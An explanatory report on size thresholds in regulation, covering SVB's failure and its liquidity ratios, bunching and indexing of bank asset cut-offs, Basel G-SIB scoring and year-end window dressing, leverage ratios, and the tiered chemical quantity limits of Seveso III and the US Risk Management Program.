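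SVB's other weakness was that it had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which fell in price as the Fed raised interest rates. At the end of 2022, the bonds it classed as available for sale had cost $28.6 billion and were worth $26.1 billion. SVB had chosen to leave such losses out of its capital, as the rules allowed. It also had bonds that it planned to keep until they matured, which accounting rules let banks carry at cost. If depositors wanted their money quickly, SVB would have to sell bonds and take the losses.

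In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank faced an outflow of $142 billion in two days, according to Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

The size bands were only one cause of the failure. In its review, the Fed called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and said its own supervisors did not act forcefully enough. SVB also broke a rule that applied to it as a Category IV bank, which required it to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of its own internal stress test. Under a stricter category, supervisors would have had more such warnings, but they had not acted firmly on the ones they already had.

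### What the earlier rules would have required

Fed staff used SVB's confidential monthly reports to recalculate its liquidity ratio in two versions. The full version would have applied under the rules in force before 2018. The reduced version, for Category IV banks with enough wholesale funding, divides liquid assets by only 70 per cent of the expected outflow.

| Month-end | Reduced ratio | Full ratio |
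|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 102.1% | 99.3% |
| June 2022 | 101.8% | 89.5% |
| September 2022 | 102.5% | 73.2% |
| December 2022 | 103.1% | 90.8% |
| February 2023 | 102.5% | 82.6% |

SVB would have passed the reduced test but failed the full one in all twelve months that the staff examined. It was about $8 billion short of the full requirement in December and $14 billion short in February. It probably needed more than these amounts, because banks usually hold more than the minimum to avoid a breach in a bad month.

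Finadium reports a worse outside estimate from the Yale Program on Financial Stability, which used only SVB's public accounts and arrived at a ratio of 75 per cent and a shortfall of $18 billion at the end of 2022. Those accounts do not show every kind of deposit and liquid asset that the formula distinguishes, so the Fed's figure is probably more accurate. *What we are learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, mentions technical disagreement over whether SVB would have failed the requirement.

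Russo argues that the shortfall hardly matters, because even the 100 per cent ratio required by the old rule would not have let SVB pay out $142 billion in two days. He calculates that SVB would have needed a ratio of about 200 per cent, and that meeting the old rule would have reduced its risk of running out of cash by less than 1 per cent. The Fed's numbers fit his claim that 100 per cent would not have been enough. A shortfall of $14 billion at a ratio of 82.6 per cent implies that the formula projected outflows of about $80 billion over a month. Duffie, a finance economist, similarly observes that more deposits left SVB in one day than the rule had projected for 30 days.

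The two calculations rest on different assumptions about behaviour. Russo takes the run as given and asks whether the extra liquid assets would have covered it. The extra $14 billion would have covered only about a tenth of the $142 billion. The Fed argues that there might have been no such run. Under the full rule, a bank would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and would have been in breach for about a year before the failure, so its managers might have raised capital or changed the bank's assets. But the Fed based its shortfall figures on SVB's actual balance sheet, and it accepts in its review that SVB might have managed its liquidity differently under the stricter rule. SVB might also have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the rule. Publishing a ratio of 73 per cent in the autumn of 2022 could also have brought the run forward.

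A higher liquidity ratio would not necessarily have solved the problem with SVB's bonds either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the ratio treats US Treasury bonds as favourably as any asset, whether or not their market value has fallen. SVB could have complied by buying more long-term Treasuries, which would have left it more exposed to rising interest rates. The funding ratio would not have revealed the problem, because its formula treats most deposits as stable. The Fed estimates that SVB would have passed the full version of that requirement.

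The old capital rule would have made more of the losses visible. Counting the available-for-sale bonds at market value would have cut SVB's core capital by $1.9 billion after tax, lowering it from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent of risk-weighted assets. That was still well above the 7 per cent it needed, including the standard buffer. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity would have stayed at cost under the old rule too.

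There is good evidence that SVB belonged in a stricter band, but only weak evidence that this would have saved it. The Fed's case is probably strongest on timing, because yearly stress tests from 2020 would have given supervisors several chances to question SVB before interest rates rose. But the tests would have helped only if their scenarios had included a sharp rise in rates.

In March 2026, the Fed proposed a change aimed at the bond problem as part of a wider capital proposal. It would require Category III and IV banks to make their capital figures better reflect the losses they can absorb (Federal Reserve, 2026, fact sheet). According to CryptoSlate, certain large regional banks would have to start counting unrealised losses. This would remove a difference between the bands rather than move a bank between them.

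### Staying below $10 billion

SVB's duties depended on the size band it happened to be in when it failed, but other banks have chosen their size with the thresholds in mind. In *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, a Federal Reserve note, Hou and Warusawitharana (2018) looked for bunching by comparing the number of banks up to 20 per cent below a threshold with the number up to 20 per cent above it. They did this for three years before the financial crisis (2003 to 2006) and three years after it (2015 to 2017).

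Before the crisis, an average of 10.5 banks had between $8 billion and $10 billion in assets, and 8.8 had between $10 billion and $12 billion. In the later period, the averages were 22.6 and 8.1. The average ratio of banks in the lower band to banks in the upper band rose from 1.2 to 3.3. More banks were reaching $8 billion as the economy grew, but few additional banks were growing past $10 billion.

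Hou and Warusawitharana repeated the exercise at $25 billion, where no important duty begins, to check whether a general change in banking was responsible. The ratio there was 1.4 in both periods. At the $50 billion line it rose from 1.6 to 2.4, but this is much weaker evidence because, on average, fewer than two banks were just above the line in the later period, so one merger could have changed the result.

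The note also cites a contrary finding by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2018), who studied the cap on debit-card fees and found that banks did not strategically avoid the $10 billion line because of it. Instead, banks above the line passed the cost on to customers by charging more for deposit accounts. Both findings could be true if banks stayed below the line to avoid stress tests or closer supervision rather than the cap. Several duties started at $10 billion, so a count of banks cannot show which one they were avoiding.

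A broader count offers only weak evidence of bunching below the cut-offs. Labonte and Perkins estimate that at the end of 2020, 160 banks were within 5 per cent below one of the asset cut-offs they cover and 128 were within 5 per cent above. Small banks are far more common than large ones, so more banks should fall just below a cut-off than just above it even if none were trying to stay under it.

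A bank can also respond to a threshold by growing well past it. If a bank with $9.9 billion of assets lends another $200 million, it has to pay for all its new regulatory duties out of the profit on those loans. If it instead buys a competitor with $5 billion of assets, it has 25 times as much new business to pay for them. Research by Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, cited by both the Fed note and Labonte and Perkins, suggests that banks approaching a threshold are more inclined to merge. A threshold meant partly to protect small banks may therefore encourage larger banks to buy them.

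The higher size thresholds seem to discourage mergers. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) describe mid-sized banks holding off on deals for fear of crossing a threshold. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion of assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and thrifts in a decade, but the Fed also examines large mergers more closely than small ones, which may explain part of the low number.

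Banks told the agency that crossing $100 billion in assets typically costs tens of millions of dollars a year in compliance staff, risk systems and stress-testing. They have an incentive to give a high figure, but even $50 million a year would be only five cents for every $100 of assets at a bank of that size. That $50 million is a lot to pay for holding one more dollar of assets, but it is small compared with the losses if such a bank fails.

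### Is size a good enough proxy?

The main argument for using total assets is that any numerical cut-off provides certainty, and this one requires little extra work because banks already report the figure every quarter. Using a single criterion may also leave fewer openings for avoidance, because each additional one gives banks something else to adjust to qualify for relief.

A bank's assets also tend to correlate with things regulators care about. As Labonte and Perkins describe, small banks are generally less active in complex trading, hold fewer derivatives and have more capital for their size. They also have fewer staff to handle new rules. When a large bank fails, the failure affects more depositors and borrowers at once, and the government is more likely to feel it has to step in.

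Size is a poor guide to whether a bank will fail. Of the 507 American banks that failed from 2008 to 2014, 438 (86 per cent) had less than $1 billion in assets. But banks that small made up about 82 per cent of the industry in 2020, and probably more during the crisis, so they may not have failed much more often than others. Many small failures can also add up to a large loss. More than a thousand institutions, mostly small, failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion by one estimate.

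Many exemptions are meant to help "community banks", which take deposits and make loans in a local area. For its research, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) identifies these banks by their mix of loans and deposits and how far their branches spread, as well as by their size. At the end of 2020, it counted 284 community banks above its size line of $1.74 billion in assets, including one with almost $23 billion. Another 52 banks fell below the line but did not count as community banks. A rule that used only the size line would have denied relief to the 284 community banks and given it to the 52 others.

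Lawmakers could reduce these errors by combining criteria. Labonte and Perkins suggest, for example, that banks above $10 billion could keep an exemption if trading assets are less than 5 per cent of the total and capital is at least 9 per cent of assets. A bank that mainly lends could then grow past $10 billion without losing the exemption. Congress instead used a second criterion to narrow its 2018 exemption from the Volcker Rule, which stops banks from trading securities for their own profit. A bank must have less than $10 billion in assets and keep trading assets below 5 per cent of the total, so a small bank that trades heavily is not exempt.

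More criteria help only if they cover the right risks. The 2019 categories already combined assets with four other indicators, and SVB was still in the category with the lightest rules of the four. Uninsured deposits as a share of all deposits, or bond losses as a share of capital, would have identified it better. Those measures are easier to choose after the failure than before, and the next bank to fail may have a different weakness. The Fed's review describes SVB as an outlier in some respects, because its customers were so concentrated and so few of its deposits were insured.

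### Raising and indexing the lines

Even a well-chosen size threshold becomes outdated if its dollar amount stays fixed. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the number of banks between $10 billion and $50 billion rose substantially from 2009 to 2017, and that their assets grew faster than the economy. Inflation and growth were carrying banks over the threshold without any decision by Congress to cover more of them. The number of banks above $50 billion did not rise similarly. Hou and Warusawitharana could not tell whether this was because large banks were limiting their own growth or because the Fed was scrutinising their mergers.

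In a few months, the pandemic pushed banks as far toward the size thresholds as several years of ordinary growth would have. Households and firms deposited government support payments and moved savings into their accounts, and banks put much of the money in Treasuries or left it at the Fed. Regulators did not want this growth to bring banks new duties, so they let those with less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 use that year's figure until January 2022. Treasuries carry little risk of default, but they can still lose value, as SVB's bonds did.

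Indexing adjusts a cut-off automatically:

new cut-off = original cut-off × (index now ÷ index when the cut-off was set)

The Fed already adjusts one bank size threshold every year, using a price index for the whole economy. Federal Reserve Banks pay different dividends on their shares to member banks above and below this threshold, which started at $10 billion. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed Bumps Bank Dividend Cutoff to $13 Billion*, the threshold for 2026 is $13.182 billion because the index had risen 31.82 per cent from its 2015 baseline.

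A line linked to a price index stays at the same real size. Nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, also includes real growth, so a line linked to it rises faster. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested linking the Fed's lines to nominal GDP in January 2026. In *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, *Risk.net* calculated that adjusting them for growth since their last update would raise them by 41.8 per cent. The $100 billion line would rise to about $142 billion, the $250 billion line to about $355 billion and the $700 billion line to about $993 billion. Five banks would leave Category III.

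The better index depends on the threshold's purpose. If assets are a proxy for the damage a bank's failure would do to the economy, GDP makes sense, since a larger economy can absorb a larger failure. If they are a proxy for the bank's ability to pay for compliance, an index of prices or wages would fit better. If the threshold were linked to GDP, a bank that grew at the same rate as the economy would never change band, even though its failure would affect more people each year.

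Regulators have meanwhile proposed several increases that go well beyond this kind of drift. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" of risk management from $50 billion to $700 billion. This fourteenfold increase is too large to be an adjustment for inflation and amounts to a decision to regulate fewer banks. PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025) reports that the change would cut the number of institutions covered from 38 to 8.

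The FDIC followed in June 2026 with a proposal to treat banks with up to $30 billion of assets, instead of $10 billion, as small when it calculates their deposit-insurance fees, Seay (2026) reported for S&P Global. The FDIC described the increase as a way to preserve the threshold in real terms and would index it in future, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Under the same package, banks would have to file plans for their own failure at $100 billion of assets instead of $50 billion.

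In September, Reuters' sources said the Fed planned to raise its highest threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion, and to start some of the duties that now begin at $100 billion closer to $150 billion. Linking the thresholds to GDP would give similar figures. U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist would have more room to grow before the toughest rules applied, and Pinnacle Financial Partners, which has between $100 billion and $150 billion, could lose some of its current duties. In the same month, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average stress-test results over two years and to seek comments on its models and scenarios annually (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). These changes to the tests don't move any threshold.

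Bowman confirmed on 6 October that later in the year the Fed would consider new asset thresholds and a mechanism to update them every five years, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. The thresholds would still lag behind economic growth between updates. If nominal GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, it will grow by about 28 per cent over five years. But less frequent updates make it easier for banks to plan, and this lag is small compared with that of a threshold left unchanged for decades. As of 1 December, the Fed was still considering the mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

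Higher thresholds would also keep a fast-growing bank under lighter rules for longer. SVB passed $100 billion in 2021 and failed before its first Fed stress test. A $150 billion threshold would have delayed the same requirements further. Indexing thresholds to economic growth would not prevent this, because a bank can grow much faster than the economy.

Bowman has also questioned how much size should count. In the same speech, which Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) summarises, she doubted that $10 billion was still a suitable limit for community banks, since a simple lender can outgrow it and enter a tier designed for more complex institutions. She would extend community-bank treatment to more banks that do traditional lending, but accepts that a bank's activities and risk profile could justify moving it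 to another tier.

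## The scoring system for the world's largest banks

The Fed assigns banks to the strictest of its four categories by a score for global importance instead of by total assets. The score comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors. The committee uses it to identify *global systemically important banks* (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world economy, and to decide how much extra capital each should hold.

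According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. The extra capital then makes failure less likely. *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (Haubrich and DeKoning, 2017), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, describes the American version, in which a G-SIB should hold enough capital to bring the expected damage from its failure down to that of a large bank that is not systemically important. If its failure would do three times as much damage, it should be about a third as likely to fail.

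### Calculating a score

Each year the committee collects data on the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. It scores them on thirteen indicators in five categories, each worth 20 per cent:

- *Size*, because competitors cannot quickly replace a very large bank.
- *Cross-border activity*, because a bank with business in many countries is harder to wind down.
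- *Interconnectedness*, or dealings with other financial institutions, which can spread losses.
- *Substitutability*, which covers services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere, such as payments.
- *Complexity*, which covers holdings that take a long time to value or unwind.

For each indicator,

indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

so a bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300. The committee averages the indicators within each category, giving half weight to two of the substitutability indicators (underwriting and trading volume). It then averages the five categories and rounds to the nearest whole number.

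The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical bank with €2 trillion of exposures, using the sample totals for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The derivatives figure is the value of the assets underlying the contracts, which is far more than the bank could lose on the contracts themselves.

| Category | Bank's amount out of the sample total (€ billion) | Score |
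|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures: 2,000 of 112,282 | 178 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims: 800 of 26,525; foreign liabilities: 600 of 21,778 | 289 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial institutions: 250 of 11,305; debts to them: 250 of 11,117; securities issued: 400 of 20,204 | 215 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients: 4,000 of 227,864; payments: 80,000 of 3,448,906; underwriting: 250 of 9,105; bond trading: 5,000 of 242,670; other trading: 5,000 of 250,876 | 215 |
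| Complexity | Derivatives: 18,000 of 715,872; hard-to-value assets: 20 of 756; securities for trading or sale: 120 of 4,445 | 262 |
| **Average** | | **232** |

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. The committee divides scores from 130 up into "buckets" 100 points wide, each with a surcharge set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets count risky loans in full and the safest bonds at little or nothing. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published the latest list of G-SIBs in November 2026.

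| Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including BNP Paribas and HSBC |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and State Street |

The invented bank's score of 232 gives it a surcharge of 1.5 per cent. If its risk-weighted assets are €700 billion, it must hold €10.5 billion of extra capital. If it cuts its derivatives by a sixth, to €15 trillion, its score falls to 229 and its surcharge to 1 per cent, so it needs €3.5 billion less capital. If capital costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, the three-point drop in its score saves it €175 million a year. Cutting another €3 trillion of derivatives would not reduce the surcharge further.

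Gandel (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that only two banks changed bucket in 2026. BNP Paribas moved up to the 2 per cent bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to the 1 per cent bucket. A bank that moves up has until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement, but one that moves down can usually benefit from the lower requirement at once, according to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The committee leaves the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. If one does, the committee will add another bucket above it.

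### Shares, caps and judgement

Because the indicators are shares of a total, the cut-offs don't need indexing as dollar thresholds do, and the committee has been able to keep them unchanged since 2012. A bank with €1 trillion of exposures would have scored 151 for size at the end of 2013 but 89 at the end of 2024, because the sample total had grown by 69 per cent. But if every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change, although the whole system might be more dangerous. The committee converts everything to euros, so a stronger dollar raises American banks' scores even if they do no more business.

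In 2013 the committee found that equal weights gave substitutability too much influence on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (holding securities for clients), so it capped that category at 500 points. Substitutability can therefore add at most 100 points to a bank's overall score, which is not enough on its own to reach 130. A bank at the cap can also take on more of this business without raising its score. The committee hoped to find a better measure and remove the cap, but the cap was still in the published method in late 2026.

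Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below 130 to the list or move a bank between buckets, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence of the damage its failure would do. They cannot do either merely because a bank looks likely to fail. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower surcharge for its own bank than a higher one, which makes it harder for countries to protect their own banks.

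### Do the extra indicators add information?

Collecting thirteen indicators is worthwhile only if they add information beyond a bank's size. Haubrich and DeKoning tested this by fitting a line that predicts a bank's overall score from its total exposures. It predicts 147 points for a bank with $1 trillion of exposures and 294 for one with $2 trillion. The R-squared was 0.91, so size seems to explain nearly all the variation in scores.

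They also used principal component analysis, which finds the hidden factor that accounts for the most variation in a set of measures. The first factor accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation and had a 96 per cent correlation with total exposures.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well size predicts the score. Size makes up a fifth of the score, so the regression partly compares size with itself. The fitted line also appears to pass through zero, and statistical software often calculates a higher R-squared for such lines.

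A line with a high R-squared can still put banks on the wrong side of the cut-off. On the Cleveland Fed's line, a bank would need about $880 billion of exposures to reach 130 points. State Street, an American custody bank, was far smaller than that. In 2015 JPMorgan Chase was more than ten times State Street's size but had only three times its score. A rule that used only size would have missed State Street, and Haubrich and DeKoning conclude that the other indicators add information in such cases.

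The Office of Financial Research (OFR), a US Treasury office that studies financial stability, examined a lower cut-off, the $50 billion line for stricter American rules that Congress raised in 2018. *Bank Size Does Not Tell the Whole Story in Measuring Systemic Importance* (2017) summarises its comparison of US bank holding companies above that line on six measures of different vulnerabilities, such as the risk of spreading losses. The country's six largest banks were all among its eight G-SIBs, but size and risk were less closely related among smaller banks. The OFR concluded that a combination of factors could replace the line and identify a much smaller group for strict rules. Some fairly large but simple banks would get relief, while smaller ones that were complex, provided unusual services or relied on short-term wholesale funding would stay under the strict rules.

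The two studies' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. Size is enough to identify the very largest banks, but the extra indicators matter more for specialised banks and those near a cut-off. Neither study shows that the full score predicts the damage from a bank's failure, because there have been too few such failures to test it. The OFR did find that measures built from market data identified broadly the same G-SIBs as regulators did, but investors may have been influenced by the regulators' list.

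### Shrinking at the end of the year

Most of the thirteen indicators are year-end balances, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking them in December and letting them grow again in January. Regulators call this *window dressing*.

*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, a 2019 European Central Bank working paper by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end and so lowered their surcharges. Banks with more to gain and banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily made larger reductions.

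Year-end is also a quiet season in many markets, so some of this shrinkage might have happened anyway. To separate seasonal effects from window dressing, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, used supervisory data to estimate quarterly scores for a large sample of European Union banks and compared how G-SIBs and other banks changed at year-end. The G-SIBs' adjustments were markedly different, and tight capital requirements played an important part. The comparison is imperfect because G-SIBs do more business that may be seasonal. But banks with more to gain from a lower score shrink more, which a quiet December would not explain.

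The size of the effect is harder to estimate. In its own research, the Basel Committee attributes around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the committee lacked robust evidence of such behaviour. Naylor (2024) acknowledges that earlier studies covered too few banks or too short a period, and presents a larger data set.

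Window dressing also affects banks that don't do it. If other banks temporarily removed 5 per cent of all the derivatives in the sample, the invented bank's share would rise and add almost a point to its overall score. A bank just below the next bucket could move into it without changing its own business. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, the 2022 journal version of the European Central Bank study, adds that markets may work less well at year-end if large banks withdraw some services.

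### Averages and narrower steps

One remedy is to average the indicators over the year. In a 2024 consultation, the Basel Committee considered averages of daily, month-end or quarter-end values and saw advantages in daily ones. Suppose the invented bank has €18 trillion of derivatives for most of the year but €15 trillion for the last ten of its 250 working days. Its year-end figure would be €15 trillion, but its daily average would be about €17.9 trillion.

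| Measurement | Derivatives counted (€ trillion) |
|---|---|
| Year-end | 15.00 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 17.25 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 17.75 |
| Daily average | 17.88 |

Any of the averages would keep the bank in the higher bucket. But if the average used quarter-end figures, the bank could shrink four times a year instead of once and still report €15 trillion. A daily average would count each cut only for the days it lasted, but would require more reporting.

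The other remedy is to make the steps smaller. If the surcharge rose by 0.1 percentage points every 20 points, instead of 0.5 every 100, crossing an edge would raise the invented bank's capital requirement by €0.7 billion instead of €3.5 billion. But there would be five times as many edges, so more banks would be close to one. If scores were spread evenly, the average reward for losing three points would be the same. Smaller steps therefore reduce the jump at each edge, but averaging does more to stop window dressing.

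The Basel Committee (2026) published its final changes on window dressing on 16 October, along with a consultation on the scoring method. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, writes that raising the size threshold for reporting from €200 billion to €350 billion could remove 60 per cent of the banks that report their indicators but are not in the scored sample. No bank's score would change, because the figures from these banks do not enter the totals.

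American G-SIBs calculate two surcharges and must meet the higher one. The first follows the Basel method. The second replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, and multiplies each bank's amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a global total. Economic growth therefore raises a bank's second score even if its market share stays the same. The Federal Reserve proposed averaging and narrower surcharge steps in March 2026.

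The Federal Reserve would lower the coefficients once and then adjust them every year for inflation and real growth. It would also set the second surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, the whole package would lower the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal would cut the surcharge too much or too little. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), a note from a lobby group for large banks, argues that it would only partly undo the increases caused by economic growth. A Risk.net article, *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, argues that it would cut too much. The article estimates that the proposal would reduce surcharge capital by 10 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for a simple update. It also calculates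 that indexing to growth since 2015 would have reduced the coefficients by 39.4 per cent by 2025.

The funding measure currently divides a bank's wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets. The Fed wants to remove that division, and the banks disagree about this. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change. Suppose one bank has $300 billion of wholesale funding and $1,500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and another has $150 billion and $400 billion. Under the current formula, the second scores higher (37.5 per cent against 20). Without the division, the ranking would reverse, and the first would score twice as high as the second.

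The Fed's Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finalise the surcharge rule shortly, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the gap between the American and Basel surcharges had by then reached a record, and that six US banks faced higher requirements at home.

### Simple and complicated measures of capital

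Regulators also have to choose between simple and complicated measures when they judge how likely a bank is to fail. They can compare its capital with its risk-weighted assets, or with all its exposures at face value. The second comparison is the *leverage ratio*:

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposures

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared large international banks that failed in the financial crisis with those that survived. They found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio, although it ignores all differences in risk between assets. They argued that risk weights require many estimates from limited data, and that a formula that fits past losses closely can do badly in a crisis unlike earlier ones. Complicated rules also give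 banks more opportunities to lower their requirements without lowering their risk.

The usual reply is that a simple rule would encourage banks to take more risk. Suppose a bank has €40 billion of capital, €500 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero and €500 billion of business loans with a weight of 100 per cent. Its risk-weighted ratio is 8 per cent and its leverage ratio is 4 per cent. If it sells the bonds and makes another €500 billion of loans, its risk-weighted ratio falls to 4 per cent but its leverage ratio stays the same. A bank limited only by the leverage ratio has good reason to do this, because the loans earn more and require no extra capital.

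The 2012 finding does not settle how well the leverage ratio would work as the main rule. Many of the banks in the comparison faced no binding leverage requirement before the crisis, so they had little reason to manage the ratio. If they had faced one, the ratio might have predicted less well, as Goodhart's law suggests. But the same objection applies to risk weights, which banks already had strong reasons to work around.

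Regulators now use both the risk-weighted capital ratio and the leverage ratio, so a bank that exploits the gaps in one may be constrained by the other. For example, BNP Paribas's higher G-SIB score raises its surcharge by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets. Its minimum leverage ratio would also rise from 3.85 to 4.10 per cent in January 2028, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). The bank's actual leverage ratio was 4.44 per cent in September 2026.

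## Quantity limits for dangerous chemicals

Chemical-safety law weights substances by how dangerous they are, much as bank capital rules weight loans and bonds. The weights come mostly from toxicology and physics, not from records of past losses. The number of people a gas leak can poison depends on how much gas escapes, how toxic it is and how easily it spreads. Regulators use toxicity and ease of spreading to set a quantity limit for each substance, with low limits for the most dangerous ones. Dividing the quantity on a site by that limit gives a rough measure of the possible harm.

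### The two tiers of the Seveso Directive

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976, sets two quantity limits for each dangerous substance. A site that reaches only the lower limit is a *lower-tier* establishment, and one that reaches the upper limit is *upper-tier*. The limits are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine. The directive names some substances individually and covers the rest by hazard class, such as acutely toxic or flammable, so a new poison has a limit without a change in the law.

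| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the authorities which substances are on site, and how much | Yes | Yes |
| Written policy for preventing major accidents | Yes, with simpler arrangements allowed | Yes, with a full safety management system |
| Safety report showing that the operator has identified and controlled the hazards | No | Yes, reviewed at least every five years |
| Emergency plans | No plan required by the directive | Plan for the site, and information for the authorities' plan for the area around it |
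| Routine inspection, unless the authority schedules visits by each site's hazards | Every three years | Every year |

If the limits applied only to one substance at a time, an operator could keep just under 10 tonnes of chlorine, just under 20 tonnes of bromine and so on, and have none of these duties. The directive therefore adds up each substance's quantity divided by its limit:

q₁ ÷ L₁ + q₂ ÷ L₂ + q₃ ÷ L₃ + …

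where q is the quantity of a substance and L is its limit. If the sum is one or more, the tier applies. The operator calculates it once with the lower limits and once with the upper ones. Suppose a site holds 8 tonnes of chlorine and 12 tonnes of bromine, each below its own limit.

| | Chlorine | Bromine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using lower limits | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Using upper limits | 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 | 12 ÷ 100 = 0.12 | 0.44 |

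The site is lower-tier. If its stocks grew to 20 tonnes of chlorine and 40 tonnes of bromine, the second sum would be 1.2 and the site would become upper-tier, although neither stock would have reached its own upper limit.

The weights are approximate. By the lower limits, a tonne of chlorine counts as much as two tonnes of bromine, but by the upper limits it counts as much as four. Operators calculate separate sums for toxicity, for fire and explosion, and for harm to the environment, so bromine, which is toxic but does not burn, is not added to propane. Where the substances are on the site mostly does not affect the sums, except that the operator may leave out a stock of up to 2 per cent of its limit, but only if it is somewhere it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

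The limits apply to the largest quantity likely to be present at any time, which prevents the kind of window dressing that large banks do in December. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2016) explained that exceeding a limit even briefly can bring a site under the directive. It added that if a site's stock briefly falls below the limit, the operator may prefer to keep complying to avoid resubmitting the notification and safety report.

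A site's tier does not depend on its distance from homes. Once a site is in a tier, governments must consider safe distances when they allow new building nearby, and must identify neighbouring sites where one accident could cause another.

### The US Risk Management Program

The American counterpart is the Risk Management Program (RMP), run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) links the program to the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, and a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas. Congress passed the underlying law in 1990. The EPA adopted its list of substances in 1994 and the accident-prevention rules in 1996, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

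The EPA's list has 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, with thresholds from 500 to 20,000 pounds. The agency set each threshold by considering how toxic or flammable the substance is, how readily it disperses and how much of it could kill or injure people if it escaped. The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes), so the American program covers much smaller stocks of it than the European directive does.

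The American test is narrower in other ways. A substance that is not on the list has no threshold, however dangerous it is. The EPA also compares each substance with its threshold separately, within a single process. Several tanks can count as one process if they are connected or close enough to be involved in the same release. A process with 2,400 pounds of chlorine and 9,900 pounds of anhydrous ammonia (threshold 10,000 pounds) is outside the program, although a Seveso-style sum would come to 1.95.

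A process above a threshold goes into one of three program levels.

| Level | Which processes | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | No accident with serious effects off the site in the past five years, and a worst-case release would not reach the public | Analyse the worst case, report past accidents and coordinate with local emergency services |
| Program 2 | All others | The same, plus a basic prevention programme and a management system |
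| Program 3 | Not eligible for Program 1, and either in certain industries or covered by the federal workplace regulator's process-safety standard | The same, plus a full prevention programme with detailed hazard analysis |

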